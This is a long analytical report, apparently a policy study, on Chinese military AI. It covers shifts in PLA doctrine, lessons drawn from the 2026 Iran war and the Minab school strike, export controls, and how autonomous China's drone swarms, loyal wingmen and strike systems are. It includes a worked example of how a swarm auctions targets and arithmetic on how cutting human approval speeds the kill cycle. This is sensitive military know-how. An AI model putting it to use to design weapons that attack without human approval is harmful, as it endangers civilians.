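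Nothing in the account requires a language model, and most of what the officers praised is ordinary informatization. The newspaper also had an incentive to choose a unit where things went well. The report is still useful evidence of what commanders value, and the planning algorithm that Li and Zhao called the key to new combat power barely appears in it.

The air force has found a use with less at stake. At a desert unit that PLA Daily described on 11 July, pilots rewatch their practice fights on a large screen while comments on the decisive moments appear alongside. A mistaken comment does little harm because the pilots remember what happened and can dispute it. Each session can also produce a labelled record of a fight, data that engineers lack for training decision software.

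### From "accelerate" to "step by step"

The national orders changed too. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, was the first whose period began after language models had become useful. On 30 July the Politburo, the Party's leading body, held a study session on military modernisation. Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office lectured, and Xi then spoke about the plan's five years. The table compares the wording of both with the earlier orders.

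| Date | Text | Military task |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | Use AI to support command decisions, "military deduction" and defence equipment |
| October 2017 | Xi at the 19th Party Congress | "Accelerate the development of military intelligentization" |
| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | Develop "intelligentized weapons and equipment" faster |
| October 2022 | Xi at the 20th Party Congress | "Speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" |
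| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Unmanned intelligent combat forces, the means to counter them, better use of data, and an "intelligentized military system" |
| July 2026 | Xi to the Politburo | More military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, and an "intelligentized military system" built step by step |

In 2017 the State Council treated defence as one use of AI among many, but by 2026 the leadership was ordering the creation of forces and a system. "System" (体系, *tixi*) again means the whole network, not a single product. The change puts AI at the centre of how the PLA is to be organised. It also makes progress harder to measure, because a network can't be counted the way drones can.

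According to Xinhua, Xi's phrase was 逐步构建智能化军事体系, to "gradually build an intelligentized military system". He set no date, and in 2017 he had told the PLA to "accelerate". The change to "gradually" (逐步, *zhubu*) need not mean a loss of confidence, because Xi applied the word to a much larger undertaking and in the same sentence asked for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology at once. Between those two demands he called for deeper work on the "network information system" (网络信息体系), which links the PLA's sensors, headquarters and weapons, so the leadership still treats the networks as unfinished.

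Xinhua's account of the speech contains none of the theorists' three ingredients, not even data, which appears in the plan's defence chapters. Algorithmic advantage therefore remained a theorists' goal in the summer of 2026, nine years after the State Council put algorithms at the core of its civilian programme.

Xi's language on civilian support had also changed. The 2017 plan had a paragraph on military-civil fusion. In July 2026 Xi spoke of an "integrated national strategic system" and of cooperation between the military and local authorities, and Xinhua's account does not use the older phrase. The demand that ministries and provinces support the armed forces is much the same. Xi also wanted stricter supervision of major projects to guarantee their quality and prevent corruption. More checks might slow the purchase of software, which can be out of date within a year.

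### The Iran war as a test of the theory

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper says advanced AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

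Much of the attention went to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven and combines data from many sources. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that it helped with the first 1,000 strikes. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicted that people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI (quoted in Small Wars Journal, *The First AI-Driven War*, 2026).

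A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, a rate that may owe more to preparation than to machine speed. Planners can choose fixed targets such as air bases months before a war, and the supply of aircraft and missiles limits how many they can hit. After the first day the average fell to roughly 250 targets a day, which would fit a force that started with a prepared list. Neither Cooper, who was defending a campaign, nor Sankar, who was selling a product, separated the software's contribution from that of the planning and the extra firepower. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that misunderstandings about AI in the strikes hide the deeper question of how quickly armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed.

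PLA Daily largely accepted the American account. Liu Zhen (2026), in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, summarises a 23 April commentary in which the newspaper called the war a "turning point". It argued that an army had for the first time used AI throughout an operation, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessing results, and that this had "validated" the technology's value. PLA thinkers, who had taken their main lesson about AI from a board game in 2016, could now cite a war, although one in which the stronger side had struck a much weaker one.

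The commentator's list of priorities began with early-warning software that tracks the enemy, raises alerts and predicts intentions. Next came programs that generate several battle plans, compare them quantitatively and respond to sudden threats within seconds. Logistics software would predict when equipment needed parts, and unmanned vehicles would carry supplies over the dangerous last stretch to the front. Weapons would home in on targets despite jamming, and unmanned craft would attack in swarms, though under the principle of a "human in the loop". The commentator also wanted "anti-AI" methods for disrupting an opponent's kill chain. Li and Zhao had said little in 2020 about this half of command of intelligence, which is denying it to the enemy.

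China's defence ministry used the same war to criticise Washington. On 11 March it warned that relying too much on AI in lethal decisions could weaken accountability and ethics in war, and said that people must keep control. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in the Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18*, call this hypocritical because PLA writers were describing AI as central to future war in the same weeks. The charge is only partly fair, since a state can consistently want both faster software and human approval of each attack, and Morris and colleagues found that PLA writers keep asking for human control. Some of those writers feared a "Tacitus Trap", a Chinese expression for an authority so distrusted that nobody believes it even when it is right. In the same way, a commander whose software had failed repeatedly might ignore a correct warning.

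### The school in Minab

One American strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. On 20 September, the Chinese news portal China.com (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that US forces had used AI in deciding on the attack. Bloomberg cited people involved in the investigation.

There is reasonably direct support for the claim that AI played a part in the decision, but not for the stronger claim that AI caused the mistake. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive,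 Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

If outdated intelligence was the cause, better planning software would have made no difference, because software will plan an attack on a school if its database still lists the school as a military building. Speed may have made the problem worse, since staff who clear hundreds of targets a day have little time to ask when each one was last checked. They then formally approve each target but catch few errors.

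Some Chinese officers have drawn a similar lesson without discussing Minab. In PLA Daily on 12 October, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu, who teach at the National Defense University's joint operations college, reviewed how foreign militaries use AI in command. They wrote that when algorithms supply more of the assessments, the algorithms' speed also multiplies the harm from a misjudgment. They wanted people to recheck the results, and they wanted a record of who was responsible for what. They also mentioned the controversy over Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to rate how likely people were to be fighters and to produce lists of people to attack.

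Most of their article is more enthusiastic, and it draws more on Ukraine than on Iran. A Ukrainian system called Delta combines data from drones, satellites and public sources on one map, and ten Ukrainian drone operators using it reportedly defeated two NATO battalions in a 2025 exercise. Another Ukrainian system, Marichka, compares the forces on each side, estimates losses and draws up several plans for a brigade or regiment, but the commander still chooses the target, the time and the troops. Li and Ji say many armed forces are now trying to set up this division of labour. They noted with disapproval that Japan had hired Fujitsu to develop its own "AI staff officer" by 2028, for about 100 million yen. Marichka resembles the digital staff that Li Minghai proposed, and Ukraine, which has real data from the war, seems to have fielded one first.

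### Zhu Xiaoqian and the journals

In August 2026 Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, set out a version of the theory in China Military Science, the country's leading defence journal. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua (2026), which appears to have translated a Bloomberg report, Zhu wanted the PLA to collect and analyse huge amounts of combat data so that commanders could see the situation as it changed. He also wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

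Up to this point, Zhu's scheme is the same as Li and Zhao's from 2020, though he is more senior. Zhu added that the contest would centre on the mind, and that the PLA should aim to be ahead of its enemy in understanding the situation, in command decisions and in psychological warfare. He contrasted this "cognitive" war with the older, physical kind. He also argued that China could gain large strategic advantages from fairly small investments by concentrating on a few technologies that it controls itself, including unmanned systems, hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles that can hit ships.

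Zhu's rank gives the article more weight than a lecturer's column, and his university trains officers in communications and in commanding ground forces, so he can put some of his ideas into courses, but it is still a signed article. The word "automate" is also weak evidence because it has passed through two translations. In the same issue, a group from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed a milder decision process in which people and machines work together and algorithms help commanders handle information and develop plans. The cost argument is the weakest part of Zhu's case as far as AI is concerned. Missiles that can hit a carrier are cheap compared with the carrier, but sensors, networks and data for a whole army are expensive, and software is of little use without them.

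A broader sample gives a better idea of how typical these views are. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the American research organisation RAND, draws on more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers and on public statements by senior officers. It concludes that the PLA intends to use AI to improve its kill chains in four ways: using AI in every part of the chain, sharing information between land, sea, air and other domains, having several agents work together, and transmitting data better. The official media also often discussed logistics.

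Two of the four concern moving information, and a third depends on it, because agents must communicate to cooperate. This suggests that PLA writers had become more interested in how information moves since 2019, when Li Minghai wrote about forecasting the battle, though the comparison is loose because RAND's sample differs from the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues also found that many PLA decision-makers were beginning to see major difficulties ahead. They warn that integration may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. For example, an intruder in a network that carries every unit's data could corrupt all of it from one place.

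### Export controls and Nvidia chips

In 2017 the State Council said China lacked original core algorithms. By October 2026 the government thought China had some whose export should be restricted. The commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). Companies would need permission to install restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

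The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. It would therefore protect unpublished methods while letting Chinese companies keep giving away finished models, which win them users and influence abroad. This makes sense if officials think the lasting advantage lies in knowing how to build the next model. The ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Nothing in the proposal shows that the PLA asked for it.

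Chinese military research, however, still depends on American chips. Internetua reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces had tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Two of the universities, Beihang in Beijing and Northwestern Polytechnical in Xi'an, belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence. These attempts do not prove that the laboratories received any chips, and universities with thousands of engineering students also need chips for ordinary research. But the attempts continued for more than three years after Washington's export controls of October 2022, so the laboratories evidently still preferred American chips to the Chinese ones they could buy legally. They more likely wanted them for training new models or running thousands of simulated battles than for running a downloaded model, which older hardware can do.

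### From technology to fighting ability

"Military rules come before algorithms" (军规先于算法), published on 1 October 2026 in PLA Daily, the PLA's own newspaper, argues that technical advantage does not automatically turn into the ability to fight. It says muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through new organisation, tactics and command. Takagi makes a similar point about the French and German tanks of 1940.

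A month later, three American analysts began from almost the same sentence in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington that examines whether the PLA is ready for battle (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026). The title is a Chinese expression for the complacency of an army that has been at peace too long. The analysts interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt with the PLA directly. The study is a poor guide to the overall balance because they set out to find weaknesses and interviewed China's rivals. They also say that the PLA has improved in almost every area.

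Several of the weaknesses bear directly on algorithms. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means finding, striking and assessing targets that nobody planned for. The silent command post was practising this when the enemy firing position moved. Each PLA unit also has both a military commander and a political commissar. The Party sees this as a strength, but Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement and slow the response in combat. Faster software may not prevent that delay, because the two officers can still disagree when they have the same map.

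Purges have removed many of the people who would use the software. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, points out that five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 have gone. The last two with substantial operational experience came under investigation in January 2026. In Lim's view, the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi does not fully trust his commanders' competence and hopes that machines will compensate. The theory explains why Xi might tolerate empty posts at the top, but not where the interest in AI came from, because the Joint Staff Department was already asking for command software in 2016, when the PLA still had its experienced generals.

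Meanwhile, PLA Daily has published more articles giving human commanders final authority over operations that use AI. Lim's keyword search of more than 145,000 articles found 45 of these in 2018 and 153 in 2025. That 3.4-fold rise outpaced the 2.6-fold rise in articles on AI in general, from 967 to 2,513. Lim acknowledges that keyword counts only measure how often a newspaper repeats a formula. Human authority also depends on commanders being able to tell good advice from bad, and an officer promoted for loyalty who has little operational experience may simply accept the AI's recommendations.

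Corruption could damage the algorithms. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, invented maintenance and logistics records, and false evaluations among its effects on the PLA. Engineers would use such records to train software to predict breakdowns, plan supplies or judge which units are ready to fight. If a brigade falsely reports every vehicle as serviceable, a program trained on its records will predict that its vehicles never break down. Cleaning the data would mean finding out which officers had lied, and the people who know best are often those who signed the forms.

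Jones and colleagues advise the United States and its partners to attack PLA networks early in a war, using cyberattacks, jamming and long-range weapons to create confusion between levels of command. The unit with the silent command post had rehearsed losing one link and recovered by changing frequency. An enemy following this advice would try to cut many links at once, and the staff would need the radios, runners and paper maps they had been glad to give up.

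## Unmanned weapons from early swarm tests to 2026: what has been built and how autonomous it is

An enemy who jams the PLA's communications links would cut off its drones as well as its command posts, and a drone that has lost contact with its operator can do only what its software allows. China has built many kinds of unmanned weapons since 2016, but how much they can do without people is harder to establish. Software can steer a drone, keep it in formation, recognise a tank, choose which of several tanks to attack, or carry out the attack, and it can do any one of these tasks while people do the rest.

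### From formation flying to a strike on a test range

The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) flew 67 small fixed-wing drones together in November 2016, 119 in June 2017 and 200 in May 2018. In a similar test in October 2016, three US fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones, according to *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms*, a Chinese review of the field by He, Chen and colleagues (2024).

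These numbers are a poor measure of autonomy. A drone can keep formation if it has data on its own position and its neighbours', without recognising anything on the ground. The early flights showed that CETC could launch many drones quickly and keep them from colliding, which an attacking swarm also needs, but they did not test the harder tasks.

In November 2024 CETC displayed a military drone launcher, the Swarm-2, at China's largest air show, in Zhuhai. The vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so it can launch them all in about two minutes and 20 seconds. It is part of Atlas, a system in which one operator can control up to 96 drones. In March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed what it called the first demonstration of the full process (*China-Drone Swarm Operations System*, 2026). Atlas searched a test range where engineers had placed three similar-looking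 targets, identified one as a command vehicle and launched its drones. One drone hit the vehicle.

This went well beyond formation flying, but random guessing would also have picked the right vehicle one time in three. CCTV reported a single success and mentioned no jamming or decoys. It also did not make clear who approved the attack. An engineer named Zhang Wei announced that "we will carry out an autonomous strike", which could describe either drones that steer themselves to a target a person has confirmed or drones that need no confirmation.

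*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes a bolder claim that CETC engineers made on state television. They said that with "zero signal" and no human control, the drones "still know how to complete the mission together". Hosford finds this more credible because civilian Chinese companies have announced similar advances, but this is weak support because those companies also have products to sell. Losing the signal after a person has assigned the targets is also very different from operating without a signal from the start.

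The PLA's National University of Defense Technology has tested a larger swarm. In a programme CCTV aired on 20 January 2026, one soldier controlled more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles. Some searched, some jammed or acted as decoys, and others were assigned to attack. NDTV, relaying a South China Morning Post report, adds that the drones trained in simulators and real flights. When researchers jammed the drones, they planned their own routes and kept searching.

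A soldier who spent ten seconds checking each of 200 drones would need 33 minutes, so "control" cannot mean approving every movement. The soldier might set the area and task for the whole swarm, or confirm a short list of targets and let the drones divide the targets among themselves.

### How a swarm divides its targets

Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that the drones work together through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". Xiang did not name the algorithm, but an auction is one common method that fits the description. Each drone calculates a bid for every task, and the lowest bidder takes the task. In the invented example here, with three drones and three targets, each bid is the flying time in minutes. A real program would also count fuel, danger and whether the drone carries the right equipment.

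| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Each drone sends its bids to the drones within radio range, notes the lowest bid it has received for each target, and passes that list on. After a few rounds all three hold the same list, and because they also follow the same rule, they reach the same result without a central controller. Drone A made the lowest bid, two minutes for target 1, and takes that target. Drone C made the lowest remaining bid, four minutes for target 3, and takes that one. Drone B gets target 2, seven minutes away, and the total is 13 minutes.

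The swarm's total would have fallen to 11 minutes if B had taken target 1, A target 2 and C target 3. More careful auctions find this assignment by accounting for how much longer each drone would fly if it missed its first choice. Without target 1, B has to fly four minutes longer (seven instead of three) and A only two (four instead of two), so B may outbid A for it.

This method handles losses well. If the enemy shoots down drone B and its messages stop, A and C can bid again for B's target. Jamming disrupts the method more, because if A and B cannot receive each other's messages, both may fly to target 1 and leave target 2 alone.

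The auction only assigns drones to targets already on a list. An officer may have entered all three targets by hand, or the drones' own cameras may have found them. "Autonomous negotiation" is therefore weak evidence that a swarm chooses what to attack.

### One-way attack drones

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area until it or its operator finds a target. Simpler one-way drones fly straight to a set position. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, showed two one-way models at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026: the Cloud Shadow-200, which carries about 50 kilograms, and the Cloud Shadow-500, which carries about 100. They look like the Iranian Shahed drones that Russia has used against Ukraine, according to *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

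A Shahed-type drone needs little intelligence to hit a building, because satellite navigation will take it to fixed coordinates, but it would miss the lorry-mounted launcher in the earlier example if the lorry had driven away. The state newspaper Global Times wrote that the Cloud Shadows can also attack in autonomous swarms and gather information about targets, but this cannot be confirmed from a display. Their numbers may matter more than their software. AVIC executives told the newspaper they planned to use car-making methods on production lines designed to make 10,000 drones a year, and possibly up to 100,000.

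First-person-view drones are among the smaller weapons, and an operator steers them into a target using video from the drone's camera. Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a small company, advertises a camera module for these drones that has "autonomous target recognition" and fits on a ten-inch quadcopter. Hosford thinks the company is probably looking for PLA contracts, so the advertisement is better evidence of what sellers expect the PLA to want than of what the PLA owns. It is also unclear what "recognition" means, since the module might only keep a vehicle in view after the operator has picked it out, or it might search for vehicles unaided.

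At the same show, Norinco, China's largest maker of land weapons, exhibited armed drones, some only 20 centimetres wide, that can attack a squad or even a single soldier. AsiaOne, which describes these capabilities, does not report that the drones choose their own targets.

Ordinary units train with attack drones. In early January 2026 CCTV showed a navy unit practising shooting down drones from ships as an opposing force sent several waves of them at very low altitude. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, find it most noteworthy that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's yearly training requirements, having previously appeared in occasional exercises. Regular training is good evidence that the PLA expects to use and face these weapons, but little evidence of how autonomous they are, since human operators could have steered every drone in the exercise.

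### Aircraft that fly with crewed fighters

A "loyal wingman" is an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter and takes on more dangerous work, such as attacking air defences. The best-documented Chinese example is the GJ-11, a tailless stealth drone. China first displayed it at a parade in Beijing in 2019 and showed it with its weapons bays open at the Zhuhai air show in 2021. The air force revealed in a November 2025 film that the GJ-11 had entered service.

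A year later CCTV broadcast unusually detailed footage, which Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) summarises. Operators control the entire flight from a cabin, and their training sessions usually last more than six hours. The air force can fly the cabin to the front on a transport aircraft. In the GJ-11's first live-fire strike, two newly trained operators and their colleagues hit the target with their first shot.

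CCTV says people do both the flying and the shooting, though some software must keep a tailless aircraft stable between commands. Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, supports this reading, because its January forecast for the year listed autonomous decisions by AI among the features an improved GJ-11 might gain, along with longer endurance and a heavier load.

Feihong, a subsidiary of the aerospace group CASC, took five years to get its FH-97 design from a display model to flight tests. *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) traces how the design changed. The model of the original FH-97 displayed in 2021 looked like the American Valkyrie drone, and the redesigned FH-97A of 2022 looked more like Boeing's Ghost Bat. The full-size aircraft at Zhuhai in 2026 had largely returned to the first shape, and photographs show it taking off from a runway.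 Air force markings in some of the photographs, if genuine, suggest that the service is evaluating it.

According to Feihong, the FH-97A can find and engage targets by itself once a human operator has authorised the action. That could mean that a person looks at one hostile aircraft and approves one missile, or that a person permits attacks on anything matching a description within a given area for the next hour. The photographs show only an aircraft taking off, so they are not evidence for either reading.

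Parades are even weaker evidence. At the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025, China displayed several types of wingman drone and "air superiority" drone for the first time. One stealth drone from the parade reappeared at Zhuhai in December 2026 beside another that the public had never seen. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) lists guesses about the pair that range from wingmen and reconnaissance aircraft to targets for air-defence practice. Outsiders who are unsure whether an aircraft is a weapon or a target can't infer from its shape how autonomous it is.

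AVIC exhibited models of a light fighter that it had not yet built and would make in crewed and uncrewed versions. In *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026), a Chinese expert says he knows of no precedent for making both versions of a current fighter on one production line. Aviation Week's *China Unveils Fighter Concept For Crewed, Uncrewed Operations* (2026) also lists two wingman aircraft for the air force among the exhibits.

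### On land and at sea

Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System, from the 2024 show, is closer to Li Minghai's digital staff than to a robot soldier. It sends out drones, uses what they see to model the battlefield, tracks targets, plans strikes and passes firing data to the guns or launchers. According to a video at Norinco's booth, cited in Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle*, the system did almost everything itself except give the command to fire. Defense One also reports that the PLA had used it in a recent exercise, so it was more than a marketing concept. Neither the video nor the exercise shows how often the system mistook one vehicle for another.

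A person who gives the command to fire is in the loop, but software has found the target and made the plan that the person sees.

For ground combat, Norinco displayed four-legged "robot wolves" in 2026 that share a standard body and carry interchangeable loads. One can carry sensors or a mechanical arm, and another an automatic rifle or rocket launcher. ChinaTechNews' *China Showcases J-35A Stealth Fighter, Robot Wolf Swarms and Aero-Derivative Turbines* (2026) calls squads of these robots "autonomous" but lists only what they carry. A robot that walks over rubble autonomously may still need a person to aim and fire its rifle.

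In Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026), the military commentator Shi Hong describes a longer chain of command, in which people direct humanoid robots and the humanoids command robot dogs. If a person tells a humanoid to clear a building and a dog carries the gun, the decision to shoot could rest with the person, the humanoid or the dog. Shi praises the teams as a step towards automated land warfare but does not say which would decide. China Military's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026) counts more than 460 items in the show's weapons hall, with a wider variety of unmanned systems than before.

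Underwater drones need more autonomy than the GJ-11 to navigate, because an operator cannot steer them continuously by radio. Navigating alone for days does not, however, require the authority to decide to sink a ship. A study in Taiwan's navy journal concludes that the PLA has moved from testing these drones to deploying them, and sees intelligence-gathering and blockade as their main uses. There is less evidence about armed surface vessels. Xinmin Weekly expected them to move faster towards practical use during 2026, which implies that they were not yet in practical use by January.

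### Who claims what

The table separates the functions for five systems. "Not stated" means that the named source does not settle the point.

| System | Navigation and formation | Recognising a target | Choosing a target | Attacking | Source and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 stealth drone | Operators control the entire flight | Not stated | Not stated | Operators credited with the hit | CCTV, through Global Times; in service, one reported live-fire strike |
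| FH-97A wingman | Not stated | By itself, after authorisation | Unclear what the person authorises | By itself, after authorisation | Feihong, through Newdick; maker's description, photographs of flight |
| Atlas swarm | Drones keep formation and avoid collisions | Picked a command vehicle out of three | Not stated whether a person confirmed it | "Autonomous strike", approval not stated | CETC engineer on CCTV; one televised range test |
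| Defence university swarm | Drones plan routes, even under jamming | Not stated | Drones divide tasks among themselves | Some have an attack role; no strike reported | University researcher, through NDTV; televised test |
| Norinco strike system | Sends out drones | Tracks targets | Plans and assigns strikes | A person gives the command to fire | Booth video, through Defense One; display and a reported exercise |

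The GJ-11 is the only one of the five that the PLA is known to have in regular service, and its owners claim the least autonomy for it. All claims of greater autonomy come from the organisations that built the systems.

### The PLA's own judgement

Officers writing for the PLA have been more cautious than the exhibitors. Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong wrote in PLA Daily (July 2021) that unmanned warfare was still at a fairly low stage. They expected people to do much less of the work as the technology improved, but thought that combining crewed and uncrewed forces would long remain the most effective way to fight.

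Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong, of the National Defense University's joint operations college, wrote in PLA Daily on 20 April 2023 that unmanned platforms had low intelligence and little autonomy, and were too weak for fast, fiercely contested battles. They said the platforms did not match crewed aircraft in speed, altitude or manoeuvrability, and that separate development had left them with different technical standards. They also wrote that a pilot could not keep up with events while flying a fighter and controlling every drone in the formation.

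They wanted fairly modest autonomy, with drones holding formation, avoiding threats and carrying out orders from the crewed aircraft without constant instructions. The commander would still make the high-level decisions and confirm critical events. They also warned against giving a unit more control over drones than it needs. For example, an artillery unit that wants to hit a distant target can use a drone's pictures while a station in the rear flies it. Gunners who also had to fly the drone would do their own job worse.

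Zhao and Lü's article was a signed opinion, not doctrine, and by December 2026 it was more than three years old. The Atlas test and the jamming trial suggest that engineers have made progress on the navigation and coordination that Zhao and Lü found lacking. In January 2026, two other National Defense University scholars, Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming, still expected the big gains to come later. They predicted that unmanned weapons would become more intelligent and fight more in swarms, and that the contest between algorithms would matter more. They cited a Swedish example of one soldier controlling a hundred drones.

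A PLA Daily article of 17 March 2026 shifted the emphasis from how clever drones are to how many there are. McCauley (2026) summarises it for the US Army War College in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. The article relies on Lanchester's square law, a model in which a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Under this model, 200 drones would be four times as strong as 100 of equal quality, so the smaller force would need drones four times as good to match them.

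The law fits one-way drones poorly because it assumes that every survivor keeps firing for as long as the battle lasts, whereas a drone that crashes into its target attacks only once. Doubling the number of these drones should roughly double the hits. A better argument for quantity is that a large attack can exceed what defences can stop. If a ship can stop 20 drones in one attack, sending 20 achieves nothing, but sending 40 could produce 20 hits. Such attacks need cheap drones and steady supplies, which the paper also requires, but very little intelligence in each drone.

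The same authors held that people remain critical for strategic judgement, planning and responding to sudden developments. McCauley sees this as a common theme among PLA writers, and one that raises doubts about how much autonomy the PLA will allow. The article does not update the 2023 assessment of how autonomous the machines are.

### Attacks on people without human approval

There is no public evidence that China has fielded a weapon, other than simple devices such as land mines, that selects and attacks people without human approval. In February 2024 Stokes told the American commission that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy based on AI. The strongest later evidence to the contrary is the Atlas test of March 2026, but it involved a vehicle on a test range, and CCTV did not say whether a person approved the strike or whether any unit has the system.

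Such a weapon could exist despite the lack of evidence. Autonomy is mostly software, so two drones that look identical at an air show may behave differently in battle, and a single setting could determine whether a drone waits for permission. Makers can also add functions after delivery. According to Global Times, the Cloud Shadow drones should improve through continuous updates based on operational data. Experts interviewed for Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) said the true extent of China's military AI was unclear despite the public displays. A unit's operating manual or the software from a captured drone would be much better evidence than another exhibition.

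## Why the goal favours autonomous weapons, and what holds them back

A single software setting may decide whether a drone waits for permission to attack, so the PLA's motives for changing that setting matter as much as the drone's design. A commander can use all the planning software the theorists wanted and still approve every attack. But once everything else is fast, waiting for approval starts to look like the weak point. PLA authors have noticed this, but they have also given reasons for keeping human approval.

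### The minute that approval takes

In the hypothetical ten-minute strike cycle, an officer spends one minute approving the attack. If the PLA made detection, transmission and planning ten times faster, those steps would shrink from seven minutes to 42 seconds, and the whole cycle would fall to 3.7 minutes. Approval would still take one minute, but its share of the cycle would rise from 10 percent to 27 percent.

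| Case (times in minutes) | Detect, transmit, plan | Approve | Strike | Total | Approval's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cycle | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| First three steps ten times faster | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 3.7 | 27% |
| The same, with an armed drone already overhead | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 45% |

Dropping approval saves exactly one minute in every row, even though the percentages differ, but that minute produces more hits when the rest of the cycle is faster. Suppose launchers stay in place for five minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. An army with a ten-minute cycle would catch about 14 in 100, and cutting a minute would raise that to 17. An army with a 3.7-minute cycle would catch about 48, and cutting a minute would raise that to 58. The pressure to drop approval therefore rises as the other steps get faster.

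This holds only for targets that move, since an air base will still be there after an hour of checking. An incoming missile leaves almost no time to check, which is why Yuan Yun and colleagues were willing in 2019 to give AI command authority in missile defence.

An army can also save the minute by having the officer check the target while the missile is in flight and cancel the attack if something looks wrong. The cycle would then take 2.7 minutes, the same as with no approval. But the officer would move from in the loop to on the loop, and jamming could block the order to cancel.

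Another way is to check less. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that "human-in-the-loop" is coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. This can happen without anyone ordering an end to human approval. In October 2026, a contributor to PLA Daily quoted Friedrich Engels as writing that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

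### Jammed links and cheap drones

A drone that needs permission to attack is useless once jamming cuts it off from its operators. Suppose the PLA sends 100 drones and the enemy jams 60 of them. If those 60 turn back, jamming alone has stopped most of the attack. If they choose their own targets and are right 70% of the time, 42 attack something military and 18 attack something else. Those 18 might waste their warheads on debris in the open ocean, but in the Taiwan Strait they might hit ferries and fishing boats. Chinese experts have complained that sensors struggle to tell warships from civilian vessels in crowded water.

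A drone could instead finish an attack on a target that a person assigned before the link failed. It would have to navigate and home in on the target by itself but would not be permitted to pick a new one. Both sides in Ukraine also steer drones through thin optical fibres, which radio jamming cannot affect. Jamming is therefore a strong reason for autonomous flight and a weaker one for autonomous choice of targets.

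Some PLA authors want more than that. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng wrote in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026 that soldiers, drones and command posts should all act as nodes that observe, weigh threats and judge the situation without waiting for orders. If a strike disables a headquarters, the other nodes could keep a basic cycle going. They were discussing how a force understands a battle, and did not say whether a drone that has lost contact may kill. American analysts have advised attacking PLA networks early in a war, which gives the PLA another reason to build drones that can operate without them.

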